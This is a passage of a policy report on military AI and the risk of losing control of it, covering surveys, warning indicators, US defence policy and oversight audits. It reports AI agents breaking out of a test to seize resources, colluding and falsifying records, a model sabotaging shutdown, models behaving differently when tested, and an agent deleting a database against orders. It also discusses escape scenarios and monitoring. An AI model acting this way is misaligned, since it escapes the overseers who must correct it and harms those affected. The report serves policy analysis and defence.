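The 33 per cent figure could cover anything from an AI system operating outside human control for an afternoon on a few servers to one doing so permanently across the world, so it is not a one-in-three chance of disaster. Under a loose definition, such an event had already happened by the time IST published the results, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had gone well beyond what OpenAI intended. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, partly, perhaps, because respondents pictured different events.

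Most respondents gave a much lower probability to a catastrophe before 2050 than the median respondent gave to AI operating outside human control within ten years, even though the period for the catastrophe was more than twice as long. They must have expected people to regain control in most cases, or the damage to be limited.

Even IST's researchers have blurred this distinction. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But their median estimate was 33 per cent, so at least half of them thought it would probably not happen.

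IST acknowledges that its recruitment probably favoured people who already thought AI was important. Government experience also does not make someone good at forecasting a technology that does not yet exist. The results should not be read as the Pentagon's view, let alone that of officials in Beijing or London. They do show that concern about losing control extends beyond AI companies and campaigners, and that people with long careers in security disagree about it as much as researchers do.

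The survey's timing could have pushed the answers in either direction. The survey opened on 30 April, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A respondent who answered in August, after the incident was disclosed, might have given a higher probability of losing control, but might also have considered that people regained it.

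### Warning signs

Armed forces have long used a method called indications and warning for threats whose timing they cannot predict. During the Cold War, intelligence analysts listed what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and then watched for those steps. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report for IST, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly applied this method to AI. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority.

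An indicator, in this method, is something to look out for, and an indication is evidence that it has happened. The report lists seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
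- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or human help without approval.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.
- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after deployment.

Researchers had already seen versions of all seven by February. In one experiment, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models that their computer would shut down partway through a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. Ambiguous orders, which a military operator could correct, therefore explain only some of the behaviour.

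The list mixes misalignment with ordinary error. One of its examples of goal misgeneralisation is insecure AI-generated computer code. In a study of more than 7,700 files of such code, about 12 per cent contained security flaws. Human programmers also write insecure code, and the flaws do not show that a model was pursuing some other goal. An analyst who counted every such flaw as a sign of lost control would soon have too many warnings to use.

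The report also proposes a scale for judging how serious the overall picture has become.

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research or in use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent incidents across different deployments, or two or more indicators together |
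| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control measures have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The paper took no position on the level at the time. The Hugging Face incident, five months later, shows how hard it would be to assign one. The incident began in a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents also seized outside resources, worked together to get around their restrictions and tried to falsify records. These are arguably three indicators in a single case, which suggests level 4. Two competent analysts could therefore send a minister very different warnings about the same event.

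Military analysts can check their warning indicators against past wars, and armies find it hard to hide tanks. This scale has no such record to check against, and an AI system may hide the behaviour that analysts are looking for. In joint research published in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved less covertly when they recognised that they were being tested, so a test that finds no covert behaviour is weak evidence of safety. The survey's respondents were also split on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

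Survey respondents said there was no framework for deciding how to respond to an identified risk, and the warning scale does not supply one. A ministry could decide in advance what action to take at each level. At level 3, for example, it could withdraw a model's network access until investigators had finished. It would also have to specify who assigns the level, because an official who depends on the model for daily work has a reason to choose a low one.

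### How much control has been lost

Incidents also differ in how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI escaping control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of the economic damage. They used these to add a category called "deviation", below the bounded and strict forms of loss of control, for incidents that do limited harm and are easy to stop. Their examples include a coding agent that deleted a company's database despite orders to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

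Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They adjusted for inflation the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 American government assessment used for a cyberattack on data to count as a national event. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded category, including a major war, engineered pandemics and infrastructure failures. The other four ended in human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have done far less than $1.4 billion of damage, so it would be only a deviation on this scale, even though it could reach level 4 on IST's. A planner needs both scales because an incident that does little damage may still reveal a dangerous ability.

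Money is a crude measure of a military failure. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for severity and for persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. An AI error that caused a short exchange of missiles might do less economic damage than a long power cut but matter far more.

Their advice on prevention starts from a practical difficulty: nobody agrees which abilities, at what level, would allow an AI system to escape control. A ministry can still decide what to connect a system to. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing three things:

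- **The deployment context**, meaning both the setting and the task. A model that transcribes archived documents for an army is much less dangerous than the same model in a targeting system.
- **Affordances**, or what the system's surroundings make it possible to do, such as sending email or running code.
- **Permissions**, or what the operators authorise it to do with those affordances. A system might be able to open a database but have permission only to read it.

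They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. For everything else, they would keep access to a minimum and review it at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A software update can change what a model does without anyone altering its permissions, so approval of one version should not automatically cover the next.

Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken over time, as models become more useful and competition encourages people to grant them more access. They call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause a disaster if it is misaligned or malfunctions. Since nobody can guarantee that both will always be prevented, they conclude that most paths from this state eventually lead to loss of control.

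The conclusion is stronger than the argument allows. A 1 per cent chance of disaster each year would add up to about 40 per cent over 50 years. If engineers could reduce the annual chance to 0.01 per cent, the total would be about 0.5 per cent. A risk above zero does not by itself make a disaster practically certain within any period that matters to planners. The argument is still useful in showing that solving misalignment would not be enough, because a perfectly aligned system can malfunction. Armed forces have managed a similar problem with nuclear weapons for decades by using several independent safeguards, though they have also sometimes avoided disaster by luck.

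### Testing and exercises

Respondents to the IST survey rated testing as the most effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, with about three-quarters giving it at least four out of five. International coordination came last. Many also said that the government could not do the testing itself, and that officials had to accept companies' claims because they could not check them independently. Shanahan and IST's chief executive argue for building testing capacity inside and outside government before adding more capability.

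To be truly independent, testers of defence systems would need their own questions, staff and data, enough access to change the test conditions without telling the supplier, and the authority to delay deployment. They would also need to keep testing after a system entered service. IST's February report warns that fixed tests will not be enough for systems that adapt their behaviour, and recommends continuous monitoring.

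Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos propose studying rogue AI in realistic conditions on a computer cut off from outside networks. OpenAI believed its July test was isolated, so a defence laboratory would have to test the isolation before it tested the model. The Los Alamos researchers also want greater secrecy. Companies train AI systems on public text that includes methods for detecting malicious AI, which the researchers compare to giving an enemy one's war plans. The comparison is reasonable, but outside experts cannot find the mistakes in a safeguard they have never seen. A ministry could publish its general methods and keep the specific test cases secret, as schools do with examinations.

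Tabletop exercises test people and procedures, and can expose practical gaps, such as a duty officer who does not know which company runs a model or cannot reach its engineers at night. IST ran two that included elements of an AI escaping control, and concluded that participants did not understand the possible consequences well. Such exercises cannot show how likely an escape is, because their designers decide what the AI does.

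A useful exercise would also leave the cause unclear at first. If an AI system began copying military files to an unknown server, it might be pursuing a goal of its own, obeying an intruder or following a badly written instruction. The first step in every case would be to cut off its access, but the next would depend on the cause. Investigators would have to hunt for an intruder, whereas a badly written instruction might take minutes to correct. A misaligned model would be the most disruptive, because every other unit might have to stop using the same model.

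### Whether present defence plans could cope

In their November 2025 paper, Generous and colleagues go beyond asking for better tests and argue that the defence programmes the United States has planned and funded cannot by themselves preserve its security against powerful AI, because they move too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. Planners could accept such delays as long as science moved slowly enough for them to guess what an enemy might invent in the meantime.

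The paper gives several examples of AI proving such guesses wrong. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to match the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached within the next few years. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

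These examples support the claim that forecasts based on past progress can fail badly, but they do not show that existing defences will fail, because Generous and colleagues chose fields in which AI had done unusually well, and a promising material on a computer still has to become armour that someone can manufacture. When they wrote, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They also thought that the United States could probably keep its ability to retaliate by preparing a wider variety of weapons, though this would risk an arms race. Their main near-term recommendation is a large AI computing centre at the national laboratories. Two of the three work at one of those laboratories, and the third is a guest scientist there, which is a reason to have someone else check their argument, though not to dismiss it.

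Their case is stronger on the narrower subject of rogue AI. They doubt that deterrence would work on an uncontrolled AI system, and warn that sanctions, lawsuits and even force might have no effect once it could copy itself and get its own computing power. A submarine built to deter Russia or China would do little against software running on rented servers in a dozen countries.

Planners would do better to rely on denying a rogue AI system what it needs than on deterring it. Secure passwords, guarded model weights and cloud companies that know who is renting their computers would all make an escape harder, even if the system didn't respond to threats. Deterrence might not be completely impossible, because by the logic of instrumental convergence, an AI system that wants resources has something to lose. But nobody could be sure what it valued or whether it believed a threat, and some of the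 agents in July were willing to ruin their own runs for a shared aim.

### Emergency response

Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans, drawing on a 2025 RAND report about preparing for loss of control. The report defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. Under this definition, an emergency could begin before anyone had died and before anyone knew whether the system had a harmful goal.

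Responses become more disruptive as the problem spreads. Operators can withdraw one system's permissions with little disruption, but disconnecting a military network would also stop the legitimate work that depends on it. Closing a commercial data centre could interrupt hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the emergency, and a copy of the system might already be running elsewhere. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues classify as bounded, administrators are locked out of critical systems and eventually take them offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Plans therefore have to cover both stopping the AI and restoring services, including how to tell whether a backup is clean.

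The less disruptive responses should come first because, when escapes are rare, most alarms can be false even if monitoring is accurate. Suppose an escape begins on one day in 10,000, and a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of escapes but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch 0.9 escapes on average, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. If an escape did 500 times as much damage as a stoppage, stopping the AI system after each alarm would still be worthwhile, because the expected damage avoided per alarm would be about 4.5 times the damage from stopping. It would not be worthwhile if an escape did only 50 times as much damage.

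These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. After dozens of false alarms, staff may start to ignore the monitor, as early-warning officers might. A brief automatic pause, followed by a human check, would disrupt operations less than a full shutdown and could be worth having even with many false alarms. None of the 42 respondents who answered IST's questions on cybersecurity were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits. The most common answer, from 48 per cent, was that it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, which a ministry can influence when it buys one.

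### Who would act

The company or unit running a system will usually be the first to know that something is wrong and able to stop the system fastest. It may also be the most reluctant to do so, because a shutdown loses money and reveals a failure. A contract can require a military supplier to report incidents and obey stop orders. But most frontier models run in civilian data centres for civilian customers, where a military officer would not normally have any authority.

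Generous and colleagues want dedicated response teams with resources already in place, and say that these would need new legislation to support them. They do not settle who should command the teams. If the AI system is on a military network, the armed forces have to respond. If it is in a domestic company's data centre, civilian agencies would normally lead and could ask the military for communications, generators or cyber specialists. If it has spread abroad, the government would need help from other states. Sending military hackers into foreign servers without permission could look like an attack, and a rival government might not believe that the hackers were targeting a runaway program.

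Armed forces have advantages in an emergency. They have staff on duty at all hours, practise working without normal communications and can move equipment quickly. But they know less about a commercial model than the engineers who built it, and their own tools may run on the same model. A response team that depended on the Pentagon's AI portal could lose its assistant during the emergency, or receive advice from a copy of the system it was trying to stop. The team would therefore need to practise with its AI tools switched off.

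Anyone who wanted to silence opponents or disable a competitor would also want the authority to close data centres or cut networks. If a president could use it on the basis of a secret warning, it would create a new opportunity for misuse. A law could let officials order a short shutdown immediately, but require them to get approval from a court or legislature for any extension and to publish the evidence afterwards. The first order would have to take effect before review, because even a short delay might be too long if an AI system was spreading quickly.

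## How the United States has responded

American officials have mostly focused on whether military AI is lawful, reliable and fielded quickly. Several of their rules would help people stop a system that misbehaved for any reason, but none deals mainly with a system that pursues its own goals and resists correction. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act goes furthest, directing the Pentagon to plan for AGI. It calls for policies and a report but does not limit what the Pentagon may build or buy.

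| Instrument | Date | Main subject | Bearing on misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Weapons with autonomous functions | Operators must be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways |
| NSM-25 | October 2024; replaced June 2026 | AI across the security agencies | Voluntary tests for dangerous autonomous behaviour |
| Section 1535 | December 2025 | Planning for AGI | A study of whether people can override AI |
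| Pentagon AI strategy | January 2026 | Faster adoption | No requirement |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Faster adoption and dependable suppliers | AI must be "steerable, and controllable" |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill | June 2026 | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Means of shutdown and a record of incidents |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. An updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It does not require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities,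 told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three to approve it before it enters service. If engineers later make substantial changes to its algorithms, missions or targets, the weapon needs both approvals again. Some types are exempt, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting down incoming weapons.

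Some of the rules would help against loss of control. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off, and the Pentagon must be able to deactivate any system that shows "unintended behavior". These rules are useful whether the failure comes from a bad sensor, an intruder or a misaligned goal. But they depend on the off switch working, which is safer to assume for a drone with simple software than for a system capable enough to foresee a shutdown and prevent it.

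The larger limitation is that the directive applies only to weapon systems, which excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore would not cover the military cyber agents that worry Dubber and Lazar, the 100,000 agents that staff have made on GenAI.mil, or the chatbot that produced the false report about the Chinese ship. It also would not cover general-purpose agents with network access, which people who fear losing control of AI consider the kind most likely to escape.

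### The Biden memorandum

In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, President Biden directed the government's AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before their public release. Testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from the critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

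NSM-25 mostly aimed to get security agencies to use more AI, and a company could decline the tests. Still, it covered a model's own behaviour as well as what people might do with it. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026. Three days earlier, he had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for assessing AI's cyber capabilities, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes. That order covers one of the dangers on Biden's list.

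### What Congress asked for

Congress made the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the chairs of the steering committee created by section 1535. Its members include the second-ranking officer of each service. The committee must write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system and forecast which technologies, including frontier models and chips that imitate the brain, could lead to AGI.

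The U.S. Congress asked for guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical", and it asked only for an assessment of overrides. The provision does not mention misalignment. If the committee took misalignment seriously, it could study it as part of risk mitigation and ask whether an override designed for today's software would work on a much more capable system. But it could also fulfil its duties by writing only about enemy AI and misuse.

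The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet at least once every three months. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Congress did not require the committee to announce its meetings, so the report may be the first public evidence of what it has done or whether it has met as often as required. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027. The median respondent in IST's survey expected human-level AI, the technology the committee was created to plan for, in 2032. Congress would have to renew the committee for it to be working then.

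Two other sections of the act concern more familiar risks. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The team could discover a misaligned model if it looked for one. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the senior review in Directive 3000.09, but does not give Congress a veto.

### The January 2026 strategy

Three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which contains his plan to give three million personnel leading AI models. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. One project is to develop agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from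 finding a target to attacking it).

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. This possibility makes section 1061 more important and is an argument for writing the weapons review into law.

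Hegseth wrote in the strategy's best-known sentence that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Critics have read this as a decision to tolerate misaligned AI, but the strategy does not define "alignment", and the neighbouring sentences are about how quickly units learn and adopt new tools. Elsewhere Hegseth uses the word in its bureaucratic sense, for example when he orders officials to bring existing guidance into line with the strategy. He may have meant only that commanders should not wait for every office to agree.

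Neither reading is reassuring to someone worried about loss of control. If Hegseth meant misaligned AI, he accepted the risk without estimating it or setting a limit. If he meant disagreement between offices, the public strategy contains nothing about AI systems with unintended goals, though its classified annex might.

A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" redefines responsible AI for the Pentagon. The Pentagon must avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to add a standard clause allowing "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services. One Pentagon supplier already had contract terms that ruled out some of those uses.

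### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks, including in the Maven Smart System. In February and March 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a threat to the supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers through which a foreign enemy could spy on or sabotage American systems. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

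Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits by arguing that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. His objection to autonomous weapons was not permanent, and Anthropic was willing to supply its models for most other military uses.

The Pentagon thought the terms infringed on the military's authority. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, helped lead the negotiations. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he insists on software the Pentagon can use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". His position rests on a serious principle, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses who runs an AI company. A commander in the middle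 of an operation should not have to wonder whether a supplier will find the next order acceptable.

But restricting military AI to "lawful" uses is a loose limit, because few laws cover it. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon, which wants to use them, sets the main policy on them. A supplier may also know more than its customer about how its model fails, and in most markets a company can refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Still, private contracts are a poor substitute for legislation, because a company can drop its limits when it needs the money, and the Pentagon can turn to a supplier that sets none.

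Anthropic sued in California and in Washington. By 11 September the California judge had ruled in the company's favour, but the federal appeals court in Washington had not yet ruled. Michael called the Washington case "more important" and said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of choosing a politically friendly court in California. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. A later victory for the company could therefore have little practical effect unless the Pentagon wanted to return.

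Existential risk was barely at issue in the dispute, which would have been much the same if both sides had been certain that Claude had no unintended goals. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of the risk of error, and to mass surveillance because of the risk of misuse. Both limits are indirectly connected to larger dangers. A model kept out of fully autonomous weapons has fewer ways to do harm if it turns out to be misaligned, and mass surveillance is one of the tools that Davidson and colleagues fear could be used in an AI-enabled coup.

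### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, Trump signed a new AI policy for the security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed where national security requires them. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, interprets the policy as an offer of closer cooperation to AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands.

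Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC, a civil liberties group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

These descriptions omit the passages most relevant to loss of control. Agencies must assure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to the opposite of misalignment. Agencies must prioritise research on both. By early October, the National Security Agency and intelligence officials were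 also due to submit standard methods for testing AI, and several agencies were due to have a joint strategy for managing its risks.

If officials applied this requirement strictly, they could hardly buy any frontier model, because nobody knows how to guarantee the internal behaviour of one. Anthropic and OpenAI could not prevent their own models from breaking into other people's systems in 2026. Yet the same memorandum calls for the most advanced models to be available to staff "without delay". Officials who have to meet both demands will probably accept a modest standard of proof, and how modest depends largely on the testing methods.

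The ban on supplier shutdowns also hinders one kind of emergency response. If a company discovers that a model in military use has been hiding its mistakes, it must not have the power to switch the model off, even though it may be the only party that understands the fault. The ban makes sense during a battle, when a sudden shutdown could kill the people relying on the system. The memorandum does not stop the company from warning the Pentagon, so a contract could require an immediate warning and name an officer with authority to act on it at any hour. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include malfunctions and attacks, but the public text never uses the term again. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain the response procedures.

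Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American forces and their allies. He asked what protection there would be if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Noah Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, since people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version presumably still applies.

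### "Doom loop"

Senior Pentagon officials have seldom discussed existential risk in public, but Michael did so on 10 September, at a defence industry conference in Washington. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, had written that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 150 million views. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

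Michael said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions that AI would put 40 per cent of Americans out of work or destroy humanity. He attributed the reaction to a general fear of change, which had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, and cooperation among companies and with the government, could reduce the potential harms.

Michael is right that a post's popularity is not evidence for its claims, and Coxon's date is far earlier than most forecasts support. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix many faults. An army that notices its chatbot inventing cargo manifests will stop buying it. Market pressure does less to reduce a danger that falls mostly on people who neither buy nor sell the product. A company that spends an extra year on safety bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, which is the problem in the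 racing models.

He also grouped extinction with unemployment and resentment of data centres, although someone could dismiss those two concerns and still worry about extinction. His public remarks did not explain why a highly capable system would remain under control. They are best read as a statement of priorities from the official who leads the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI. Cameron Stanley took the same position that month when he compared a slowdown to unilateral disarmament. That argument is about what a rival would do, and an official who thought the danger was real could equally make it.

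### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The report concerns Responsible AI, a programme meant to make systems safe and trustworthy so that staff will adopt them faster. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work into 64 tasks. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies guidance, and the military services and agencies carry it out.

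*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In the meantime, officials from four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems that they thought other offices could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter setting out who does what.

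GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases the respondents said no requirement for the system matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. Ten systems out of 378 are too few to support a percentage for the whole Pentagon. But the respondents would be expected to know about continuous monitoring, which is the safeguard IST's researchers recommend for systems that change their behaviour after testing.

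The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council works and to deal with the staffing problem. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

A change in who oversees the CDAO may matter as much as the vacancies. Until August 2025 the office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence. It now reports to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He is in charge of speeding up adoption, and he now also supervises the office that checks whether adoption is safe. That can work if he wants to hear about problems, but the two jobs conflict when a test result would delay a model he has promised to deliver within 30 days.

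GAO audited ordinary safeguards, so its findings do not show how the Pentagon would handle a misaligned system. They do suggest that it has little spare capacity for the problem. A three-person office that has yet to settle the basic rules for models already in use is unlikely to be studying whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

### The case for speed and the case against it

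The argument for adopting military AI quickly starts with the conduct of rivals. Trump's memorandum asserts that competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. By this reasoning, American forces with slower or less accurate tools would lose more people in a war and might kill more civilians by mistake. Caution would also make the world less safe if it left the more careless side ahead.

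Delay also keeps people on older models, which are often less reliable. Suppose staff write 10,000 AI-assisted reports a month and a new model would cut the rate of serious mistakes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Two months of extra testing would then lead to 200 avoidable mistakes. Newer models may also be better aligned. Anthropic, for example, says its newer models no longer attempt blackmail. Hegseth's strategy relies on learning through use, with operators reporting problems within days, and some faults do appear only when thousands of people use a system for real work.

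A supporter of the strategy could add that the Pentagon is mostly buying models that companies would have trained anyway, so buying them more slowly would not stop a superintelligence from escaping a commercial laboratory. A military that had used AI models for years would at least have people who understand them, which would help in an emergency.

The case against speed is that learning through use works only for mistakes that people notice and survive. An operator will report a chatbot that misreads a map, but is much less likely to report one that has learned to present its conclusions persuasively, because it seems to be working well. OpenAI's agents collaborated for days before anyone at the company intervened. A rule that puts new models into service within 30 days leaves outside testers little time to find such behaviour, and updates every few months force them to start again.

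Speed also makes it harder to change course. The Pentagon took several months to move its classified work off Claude after a dispute over contract terms. If it had been leaving because the model was dangerous, it would have had to choose between using it for months more and suddenly losing tools its staff used every day. The more deeply the next model is built into planning and targeting, the harder that choice becomes. Rapid adoption by American forces also gives rivals a reason to hurry.

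The strength of these arguments depends on how a model is used. In supply memos, 200 avoidable mistakes may well do more harm than any flaw two months of testing would find. In targeting or missile warning, one hidden flaw shared by every copy of a model could do far more damage than 200 separate errors. A ministry could therefore release new models quickly for office work and slowly for anything connected to weapons or operational networks. The January strategy asks officials to weigh all such tradeoffs "as if we were at war", which makes it harder to release models at two different speeds.

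### The position in December 2026

Senators had already begun writing stricter rules before the summer's incidents. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also drew on proposals by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that he aimed to keep people in charge of lethal force.

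The draft would write the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so that neither a new secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board could remove it. It would require ways to intervene in or stop a system's actions, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how a system chose its targets. A central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This provision is the most relevant to loss of control because it would let units learn from each other's near misses, even on classified networks. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

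The Arms Control Association notes that the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The draft would also give much of the checking of these systems to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration was asking Congress to cut by two-thirds. Requirements for realistic testing will achieve little if the office has too few people to run the tests.

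The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on its own draft and on the bill the House had passed in July. The committee's leaders did not specify in their brief announcement which of the AI rules the text kept. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, requirements for uncrewed ships, and a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. At that point the text was still a bill, and the Senate draft's protections had no legal force.

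The Pentagon's own most visible step after the summer was to organise for greater use of autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November with the timetable, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October.

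Congress must authorise a new combatant command, and the Senate draft contained a similar proposal. But the officials in charge wrote that if Congress did not pass legislation, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. A single headquarters could make safety rules easier to enforce, because one commander would be responsible for them. It could also put more weapons on common software and networks, where an intruder or a misaligned system could take over many of them at once. The commander's nomination is due about three weeks before the steering committee's report on AGI.

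## How China, the United Kingdom and other states have responded

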